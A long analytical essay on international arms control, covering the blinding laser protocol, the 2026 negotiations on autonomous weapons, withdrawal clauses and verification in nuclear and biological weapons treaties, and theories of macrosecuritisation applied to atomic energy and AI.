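Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Eye doctors and psychiatrists described what sudden blindness does to young adults. The ICRC argued that this harm went beyond any military need, because soldiers with almost any other injury recover more and depend less on others.

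The United States opposed a ban at first. Its officials feared that an enemy might accuse American soldiers of war crimes for using ordinary laser range-finders, and the army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser, officially to find and disable enemy optics. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published reports on the American programmes, and members of Congress and a group representing blinded veterans objected to the weapons. On 1 September 1995 the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. The protocol uses almost the same words. The army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in October, as the conference in Vienna was finishing the text.

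Campaigners present this as a victory for moral revulsion, won before the weapon was in general use. The timing supports them, because no new technical finding explains why the Pentagon changed its policy that summer. Some people had defended the lasers by arguing that a blinded soldier is better off than a dead one, but this argument had little effect on governments.

Sceptics answer that blinding lasers were easy to give up. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or fog weakens it. A soldier close enough to blind an enemy could usually shoot him. American forces relied more than most on pilots and optical equipment, so they had more to lose if cheap blinding lasers spread. A Chinese company was already advertising one in 1995. The treaty still allows almost every laser that armies valued, which fits this explanation.

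The campaign against blinding laser weapons probably succeeded because it made them embarrassing at a time when generals could do without them. Their low military value cannot be the whole explanation, because the American army was still paying for one a few weeks before the ban. Revulsion does not fully explain the ban either, since the negotiators rejected the broader rule the ICRC had wanted against deliberately blinding people with lasers. The protocol only partly fits Altmann's method for choosing limits on military technology, because it provides for no inspections. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 2009, but by May 2026 it had 111 parties.

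### Weapons that choose their own targets

Talks about autonomous weapons are now taking place under the same convention. Once activated, such a weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose operator chooses each target is not autonomous in this sense. An autonomous weapon need not use AI, since a sensor and a description of the target are enough.

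Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and handed the discussions to a group of governmental experts in 2017. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the group did not have to decide whether the result would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating on that basis grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. The organisation has links to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

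The experts adopted their elements on 4 September 2026. The fullest account is a Japanese article on the failure to agree to binding negotiations, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under the elements, commanders should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control. They should limit the types of target, the length of an operation and the area it covers, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. Governments should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily, and people remain responsible for attacks. A weapon does not count as autonomous under the elements if the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

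These mostly apply existing law, which already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The ICRC complained that the experts had failed to agree on any prohibitions or restrictions. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but did not get into the final text.

### What the main states want

The United States opposes new binding rules. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changes, and that governments could apply it at once without ratification. It proposed to finish a first version by the end of 2029. It also said that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Flexibility is an advantage with a technology that changes so fast, but a government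 could ignore such a document without breaking the law.

Russia also prefers voluntary guidelines. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted experts to negotiate a protocol during 25 days of meetings in 2027. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mainly developing countries, also asked for a binding instrument. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed giving the experts a year longer than the seven countries suggested, with a draft protocol due by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

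On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine countries that abstained. The vote shows broad support for talks, but the resolution asked for "an instrument", which a government could take to mean guidelines. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban.

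### The decision of November 2026

The parties to the 1980 convention met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for its seventh review conference. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference ended without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) describes how supporters of a treaty made one concession after another on the last night of talks. By about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft no longer promised a protocol, and experts were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions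 had gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and he relied partly on reports from closed meetings. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, also said that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Under the decision, the experts will spend two years writing an instrument that states how the laws of war apply to these weapons. They will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. Their report must recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol, and they must agree on that recommendation by consensus too.

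Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding result was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair. Since 2023 the experts had only been collecting elements, and now they have to write the document itself. But Russia, the United States and Israel, which ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) identifies as the main opponents of a binding result, can each still prevent one in 2028.

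### Comparing the three with the six questions

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the others. The last column of the table describes that proposal, because the parties have not yet agreed on a rule.

| Question | Environmental Modification Convention | Blinding laser protocol | ICRC's proposal on autonomous weapons |
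|---|---|---|---|
| Do governments blame an adversary or an activity? | Turning nature into a weapon on a large scale | Using lasers designed to blind people | Attacking without enough human control |
| Whom do they protect? | Other parties to the convention | Soldiers and anyone else in the beam | Civilians, and people whom a weapon might select as targets |
| Who decides? | The parties, after the superpowers wrote the first draft | The parties, by consensus | The parties, by consensus if they keep to the 1980 convention |
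| Do they suspend rules or make them? | Make them | Make them | Make them |
| Is the proposer bound too? | Yes | Yes | Every state that joins |
| Is the danger imminent or still to come? | Mostly still to come | Close, since armies had working models | Already beginning |

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they wrote the convention on environmental modification, yet its text names no adversary. Both gave up techniques they could have used against each other. The laser protocol restricted the American army as much as the Chinese one. In these respects the weapons treaties resemble the Oviedo Convention more than an emergency export ban.

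Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in some conflicts, though not widely (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). These claims are hard to check because outsiders who examine a wrecked drone cannot always tell whether a person approved the attack. If the claims are true, a treaty would come too late to prevent the first use, but it could still come before most armies depend on these weapons.

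### Is the laser ban a fair model for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners often cite the blinding laser protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. The protocol belongs to the same convention, and it shows that American opposition can end within months. Like the protocol, the ICRC's proposal combines a narrow ban on the worst weapons with a duty of care for the rest.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that campaigners have borrowed too much from earlier bans, including the one on blinding lasers. They favour regulation, but they think autonomous weapons are a different kind of problem. A blinding laser is a particular object that a treaty can describe, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a tank or a missile battery. If a drone finds a vehicle and waits for its operator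 to press a button, a software update could remove the wait without changing how the drone looks. Rosert and Sauer therefore want campaigners to ask for a duty to keep human control over the use of force, which would not depend on defining a category of weapons.

They also question the claim that autonomous weapons will inevitably kill civilians indiscriminately. Better sensors and software might weaken that claim, and the American argument about reducing danger to civilians relies on this possibility. Their earlier article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), recommended starting from human dignity instead. On that view, a machine that selects a person to kill treats the person as an object, even if it never makes a mistake. This argument does not weaken as the technology improves, but it may persuade fewer generals. Critics also ask why a death from a machine's choice is less dignified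 than one from an artillery shell fired by someone miles away.

If revulsion was enough to get laser weapons banned, autonomous weapons should be about as easy to ban. In a poll published in October 2026, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, published the poll with the polling company Dynata, so the figure may overstate support, but earlier surveys in 28 countries also found broad opposition to these weapons. The American and Russian governments still resist a treaty, which is easier to understand if the laser ban was possible only because the lasers had little military value. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link to its operator, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is much more useful to an army than a laser that fails in fog.

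This comparison does not prove the sceptics right, because politics has also changed since 1995. At that time the Soviet Union had recently collapsed, relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good, and the United States did not have to weigh a ban against fears about China's progress in AI. A narrower rule might also restrict armies less than the word "autonomous" suggests. An army that values drones able to destroy tanks despite jamming might accept a ban on machines that hunt individual people, since it could keep most of what it wants. The laser negotiators made a similar bargain when they protected range-finders.

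Rosert and Sauer's advice has partly become practice. The elements the experts adopted in September 2026 concern how people command and limit a weapon, and do not list banned weapons. This approach made agreement possible, but it also let governments endorse human control in general terms without giving up any weapon.

Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate it outside the 1980 convention. Løvold argues that serious governments will have to do so, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines after talks under the convention's consensus rule had produced only restrictions. 日本時事新聞 notes that if Russia, China, North Korea and the United States stayed out, the treaty would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unrestricted. Defenders of the mine ban reply that a treaty can make a weapon shameful even for armies that have not joined. That would be harder with autonomous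 weapons, since an army could deny that its drones were autonomous.

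## What happens when a treaty party invokes national security?

A state that joins a weapons treaty can still put its own security first. It can leave, usually by claiming that its most important interests are in danger, or it can stay and refuse to let anyone check what it is doing. Governments have done both with nuclear and biological weapons.

### The clause the negotiators wrote in 1963

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to agree a ban on nuclear tests. Earlier talks had stalled over inspections, which the West wanted because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said this demand made an underground ban impossible. He offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance.

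The three governments then argued about whether the treaty should mention leaving. Averell Harriman led the American team, Lord Hailsham led the British team, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko spoke for the Soviet Union. As Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Gromyko accepted that every state had in mind situations in which it might leave, but thought that mentioning them would weaken the treaty in the public's eyes. Hailsham agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage, but he preferred to describe the circumstances in advance because a party that owed no notice might leave suddenly. The Soviets worried that France would go on testing, and the Americans worried that China would start.

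Gromyko then offered a clause of his own, and the Americans tried to narrow it so that only a nuclear explosion in one of the three prohibited environments would justify leaving. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, he objected that this singled out possible violators, and that nobody could restrict a state's right to judge its own reasons for leaving. When Hailsham asked, Gromyko confirmed that he would reject any definition tied to a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation.

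The final wording lies between the two positions. Under Article IV, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", have jeopardised its "supreme interests" (FCDO, 1964). It must give the other parties three months' notice.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other parties to acquire them, repeats these words and adds that a departing state must also notify the UN Security Council and explain which extraordinary events it means. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has the same additions, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The convention's parties promise never to make biological weapons "under any circumstances", in the words of the UN brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), but UNODA's *Biological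 Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, also lists their right to leave in extraordinary circumstances.

### How the clause resembles a securitising move

A party to one of these weapons treaties must cite a danger to the country to leave, whereas a party to the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine can leave without giving a reason. The withdrawal clause in the weapons treaties therefore obliges a departing government to make something very like a securitising move. The country is the referent object, the extraordinary events are the threat, and release from the treaty is the exceptional measure. The government itself decides whether the danger is grave enough.

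The clause requires a state to inform the other parties but gives them no veto, so they are not an audience whose acceptance the state needs. The government may still need to persuade its own parliament or generals, and other states can punish it if they find its reasons unconvincing.

A state that follows the withdrawal procedure is also using a rule rather than suspending one. The three-month notice period is long in an emergency, and it gives other governments a chance to bargain. The requirement that the events relate to the treaty's subject should stop a state from leaving over a dispute about fishing or tariffs, although nobody is assigned to enforce it.

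### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 it admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that parties do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites at Yongbyon where American satellite photographs indicated hidden nuclear waste. North Korea answered that the sites were military and unconnected with its nuclear programme. On 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal, citing the inspection demand and a joint American and South Korean military exercise as threats to its supreme interests.

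North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 11 June 1993, one day before the notice expired, after talks with the United States. The two governments agreed in 1994 that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. This deal collapsed in late 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

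On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Its statement described American policy as a grave threat to its sovereignty and security, and denied any intention of making nuclear weapons at that stage. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

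Many governments doubted that a state could suspend its notice of withdrawal for almost ten years and then leave after serving the one remaining day. The parties have never formally settled whether North Korea left the treaty, and the chairs of their meetings have avoided the question by keeping its nameplate themselves. The Security Council did not act on the withdrawal in 2003, but after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test it imposed sanctions and demanded that the country retract its announcement.

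North Korea's fear of the United States may have been real. President George W. Bush had named it with Iraq and Iran as part of an "axis of evil", and he invaded Iraq two months after North Korea announced its withdrawal. But the IAEA had found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement in 1993, long before Bush took office. A government can be frightened and also be cheating, and the withdrawal clause provides no way to tell whether fear or cheating explains its exit, because the departing state is the only judge of its reasons. Applying Rita Floyd's first condition for a justified securitisation, an objective existential threat, would require an outside judge.

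### Why inspection can be dangerous

A state with nothing to hide might still refuse inspections, even though refusing can look like an admission of guilt, as it did when North Korea would not open the sites at Yongbyon. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. Inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles also learn where its fences, radars and fuel tanks are, and their government could use this information to attack it. Any agreement therefore has to make cheating likely enough to be caught (the transparency requirement) without making the inspected state too easy to attack (the security requirement).

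Their model has a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' joint saving from a deal, and so the largest reward the rival could offer and later withdraw. G is what the first state would gain by becoming armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a state that cheats can expect to lose, either because the rival catches it or because the new weapon reveals the breach, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

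With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the rival has to detect about 44 per cent of attempts to cheat. If the weapon is more valuable and G rises to 100, the rival has to detect about 89 per cent. Now suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than 60 per cent would reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal. The states can then agree about the first weapon but not the second. Without this upper limit, they could always agree, however strong the temptation to cheat, by adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

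The clearest of the historical cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that had hidden the weapons and also protected him. The CIA was supporting plots to overthrow him and reportedly used inspection visits to contact the plotters. Most American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

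Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies could see a battleship being built. They could not agree on limits for land or air forces, partly because Britain feared inspectors would reveal how few military supplies it had. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty over medium-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to avoid detection by satellites. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept this at home. The 1987 treaty restricted the inspectors' access, and a sensor at a Soviet factory could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

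The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arises in important cases, though this doesn't show that it caused all that spending. Their claim that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 Iraq War is also doubtful, because removing Saddam had been American policy since 1998 and some officials wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found. The trade-off also depends on judgement. For example, Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they decided that their generals were hiding incompetence more than strength. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can make adversaries willing to risk intensive verification.

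Russia's conduct under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, fits the theory well. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that Vladimir Putin's main reason was Western support for Ukraine. He also complained that the West was helping Ukraine to strike Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. Russia did not use the treaty's supreme interests clause, and it said it would keep to the numerical limits, though the United States could no longer check its compliance on the ground. The treaty expired in February 2026.

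### Technologies with both civil and military uses

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, so calling something "dual use" explains little. They consider distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and integration, which is how widely armies and industries use the technology.

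Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships, so states can count each other's warships with few inspections. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. States tolerate this because nuclear plants are few and isolated, and a visitor to one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Military and civilian drones are also hard to tell apart, but armies and companies use drones for so many purposes that an inspector could learn a great deal.

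Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five of them, including drones, cyber weapons and, since 1953, biotechnology, have been widely used and have had military uses that are hard to tell from civilian ones. The only arms control agreement they found on any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they do not count as a counterexample because it has no means of verification. Excluding it is reasonable if an agreement must be verifiable to count as a success, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a treaty without verification may still change what governments do.

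### How the Biological Weapons Convention came about

A security review led President Richard Nixon to renounce biological weapons on 25 November 1969. He ordered the destruction of the American stocks and limited future research to defence, without asking the Soviet Union to do the same first. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were unreliable and that the United States could deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. They also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

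Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time but gave way in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It entered into force in 1975 and now has nearly 190 parties. It bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, so whether a flask of anthrax is legal can depend on what it is for. The convention would ban a mirror bacterium built as a weapon but not one built for peaceful research.

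The treaty has no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can consult the suspected state or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this partly because the United States had already given up the weapons and they did not expect a state that cheated to gain much.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three states that held the convention's official copies, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

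Western governments began to learn the scale of the programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in the first half of 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States that autumn and gave a fuller account. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and had assumed that the Americans were hiding their work better. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

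The Soviet government never invoked its supreme interests to withdraw. Withdrawal would have required it to tell the Security Council what it feared, and it could get the weapons secretly without withdrawing. No leader had to persuade an audience that an emergency existed. Military and civilian officials ran the programme as a classified, routine activity, which is closer to Didier Bigo's picture of security as everyday professional work than to a securitising speech.

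### The inspection protocol of 2001

In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Russia kept its military laboratories closed, and the arrangement broke down within a few years. Russian teams had meanwhile visited sites of the American drug company Pfizer, and the visits left the drug industry worried about its trade secrets.

From 1995 the convention's parties negotiated a protocol to add verification. Under the 2001 draft, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of these at random after giving notice, and a new organisation could investigate suspected breaches. The parties still disagreed about export controls and the scope of visits. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not improve confidence in states' compliance and would put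 national security and confidential business information at risk.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the American government claimed that the inspections were too weak to meet the transparency requirement and too revealing to meet the security requirement. If both were true, neither stronger nor weaker inspections would have helped. The claim is plausible for biotechnology, because a small team can grow a dangerous microbe in ordinary equipment and then clean the equipment, while inspectors may see valuable production methods.

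The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, without live microbes, and that the Pentagon planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials described this as defensive research, which the convention allows. Critics replied that Washington would have accused any other country doing the same of breaking the convention. Inspectors might have exposed these projects, but the trade-off between inspection and secrecy explains only part of the US decision to reject the protocol. The Bush administration disliked several arms control treaties, and it told the parties that it would not accept the protocol even with changes.

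### The talks in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Its parties have promised one another annual reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories, but only about half send them. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate, which was the first use of the convention's complaint procedure. Only China voted with Russia, and most members abstained.

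Later that year the parties set up a working group to consider stronger measures, including verification. It was supposed to finish before the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, and by the end of 2025 if possible. Kazakhstan (2024) gave the group a draft treaty for an International Agency for Biological Security, with a conference of member states and an executive council. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. That changed the tone of American policy, but an AI system would still need laboratory data, and governments would have to decide how much they could safely share.

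### Are exit clauses the price of getting states to join?

These cases make it difficult to treat prevention and securitisation as mutually exclusive. A preventive treaty can contain a clause that lets each party return to emergency reasoning, and a party can use secrecy to undermine a treaty it publicly supports. Some governments exclude security from the outset, as in the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which does not oblige them to apply it to activities that protect national security. The six questions still help to classify particular measures. North Korea promised not to build a bomb under a rule that restricted nearly every party, but it decided alone to withdraw and named an adversary when it did.

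Defenders of exit clauses reply that governments would not join without them. In 1963 Harriman told Gromyko that the clause was "absolutely essential to obtain Senate ratification", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*. He warned that senators would otherwise attach a reservation that the Soviet Union would like even less. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, well above the two thirds required. Nobody can tell how many of the 80 votes depended on the clause, and negotiators often cite a difficult parliament to win a concession.

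Supporters also argue that such a withdrawal clause does little to weaken a treaty, because a frightened state would leave anyway. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* makes this point to the U.S. delegation, asserting that a withdrawal clause diminishes neither a state's sovereignty nor its power to abrogate a treaty. Under international law, however, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A government that believes its survival is at stake may leave despite this rule, and it is better that it give notice first.

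The record partly supports the defenders of exit clauses. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no state has left the test ban or the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union committed the worst known breach of the biological convention while still a party to it, so removing the exit clause would not have prevented the breach. Stronger inspections might have, although the Soviet Union would probably have refused to sign a treaty that required them.

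North Korea's case shows a risk that this defence leaves out. A state can join the treaty, build up nuclear material and expertise as a member, and then leave with both. Several governments have proposed requiring a departing state to return nuclear equipment it received as a party or keep it under inspection. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before it withdrew, and undertook to address any future notice of withdrawal without delay.

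## Does declaring a threat to all humanity help states to agree?

A government that invokes its supreme interests to leave a treaty claims that its own country is in danger. Scientists, campaigners and some presidents have made the larger claim that a danger threatens everyone alive and that governments must set aside their quarrels to meet it. Such claims have not made agreement easy on atomic energy or climate change, although governments that believed them should find it easy to agree, since no leader wants a whole population to die. The treaty that worked best, on the ozone layer, owed only part of its success to alarm.

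### Security on a larger scale

The Copenhagen School at first thought humanity made a weak referent object because it has no outsider to unite against. The American war on terror and the growing environmental movement led two of the School's founders, Buzan and Wæver, to reconsider. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) used the word macrosecuritisation for securitisation on behalf of something larger than a state, up to the whole of humanity. A powerful macrosecuritisation gives smaller fears a common explanation. During the Cold War, for example, a government could present a strike, a border dispute and a foreign newspaper as parts of one struggle between East and West. Buzan and Wæver call a set of linked securitisations a constellation.

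Dalaqua (2013), in *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, a study of the campaign against nuclear weapons, explains that the two scholars compare cases by the scale of the referent object, the number of sectors the claim reaches, and how strongly the relevant audience supports it. They also think that a claim on this scale needs a universalism, a belief that people in many countries can share. Liberals and communists each believed that their way of life would suit everyone, which is an inclusive universalism. Nazis claimed superior rights for one group, which is an exclusive universalism. Others defend the rules that states already share (existing order universalism) or warn of a physical danger to people everywhere, such as nuclear war (physical threat universalism).

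The Cold War macrosecuritisations were the strongest of the last century, and each had a human enemy. The campaign against nuclear weapons instead treated the weapons themselves as the threat. Buzan and Wæver describe it as a lasting and sometimes influential movement that never had more than minority support. Governments came to accept that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, but the superpowers had their own reason to agree, since stopping the spread preserved their lead. They didn't accept abolition, the campaigners' remedy. Dalaqua concludes that the language of survival got activists a hearing from officials but did not bring about disarmament.

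She also notes that Buzan and Wæver do not say when a macrosecuritisation has succeeded. They suggest that researchers judge its power indirectly, by its effect on other securitisations. Anyone who wants to explain why such attempts fail first has to define failure.

### Sears's explanation of failure

In *Existential security*, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed a security policy that would put the survival of humankind first, and warned that thinking in terms of national security could make threats to humankind worse. In his doctoral dissertation, which he defended in October 2022 according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), he asked why states so often fail to act against such threats. He died in March 2023, before he could turn the dissertation into a book.

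Sears starts from the fact that no world authority can declare an emergency on behalf of humankind and then act on it, so only the great powers acting together can do so. He argues that two views of the threat compete within each great power. In "humanity securitisation", a technology endangers everyone and all states should restrain it. In "national securitisation", a rival endangers the nation, and the remedy may be to get the same technology sooner or in larger quantities. If the national view prevails in the main capitals, leaders fear one another more than they fear the common danger, and the macrosecuritisation fails.

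Three conditions influence which story prevails. The first is whether the distribution of power between states is stable, because a state that is losing its lead has more to fear from restraint. The second is how much influence people with an interest in either story, such as generals or scientists, have over the government. Sears adds a third, the personal beliefs of political leaders. He examined atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. This choice of cases later made his theory popular with writers on AI policy.

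Sears also compared a longer list of issues more briefly. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a colleague at Cambridge, reports which issues Sears thought the great powers had accepted as existential threats that called for extraordinary action. The complications in the table come from the later history of each issue.

| Issue | Did the great powers agree, according to Sears? | Complication |
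|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Five states kept theirs |
| Biological weapons | Yes | The Soviet Union secretly built more |
| Nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause | Yes | The superpowers had several other reasons to cut their arsenals |
| International control of atomic energy | No | Both sides claimed to want it |
| Climate change | No | Nearly every state has joined ordinary treaties on it |
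| Abolition of nuclear weapons | No | A 2017 treaty bans them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Loss of biodiversity | No | Parties to the biodiversity convention set common targets without any emergency, but the United States is not a party |
| Artificial intelligence | No | The outcome is still open |

Belfield doubts that the biological weapons treaty should count as a success, because the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale. As an example of great powers cooperating, he would have added the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in which the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. The omission matters because that treaty would show that rivals can agree to limits on both of them while they continue to threaten each other.

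### What Sears's comparison can and cannot establish

A close study of a few cases can show how events unfolded, such as whether officials who had favoured common control changed their minds when they came to fear a rival. It is much weaker at showing how often rivalry defeats agreement. With only three detailed cases and three conditions to explain them, a reader can usually find some combination of conditions that fits the outcomes.

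Sears may also have built part of the answer into his definitions. If a macrosecuritisation succeeds by definition when the great powers agree, we learn very little from finding that it fails when they disagree. To avoid this circularity, a researcher has to measure rivalry separately, using evidence that predates the outcome. Sears tries to do this with his three conditions, since someone could in principle judge the balance of power or read a president's letters without knowing how the negotiations ended.

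His definition is also awkward because it depends on whether states took extraordinary action, so governments that dealt with a danger through routine but effective regulation might not count as having succeeded. A quiet treaty and a complete collapse of talks can both count as failures. The atomic negotiations of 1946 fit his theory best, because the claim to speak for humanity was explicit and the talks clearly collapsed.

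### A plan to put atomic energy under international control

Nuclear weapons first gave humans the means to make themselves extinct, as Deudney (2024) points out. The bombs of 1945 were far too few to do that, but several scientists who had built them could see where the technology would lead. In June 1945 a group in Chicago under James Franck warned the American government that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would start an arms race. Three months later the outgoing secretary of war, Henry Stimson, advised President Harry Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly about control of the bomb.

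In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed in December to support one. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. The commission was to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, with inspections to protect states that complied from violations by others.

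The American government needed a plan to offer, so a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to work one out. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity authority, led the consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the technical ideas. The State Department published the result, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

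The consultants concluded that a treaty backed only by inspectors would not work. The same factories could process uranium for power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to watch every stage in every country. The job would be tedious, so able scientists would avoid it. As long as nations ran the plants, each would also suspect the others of preparing to make weapons, and would prepare too.

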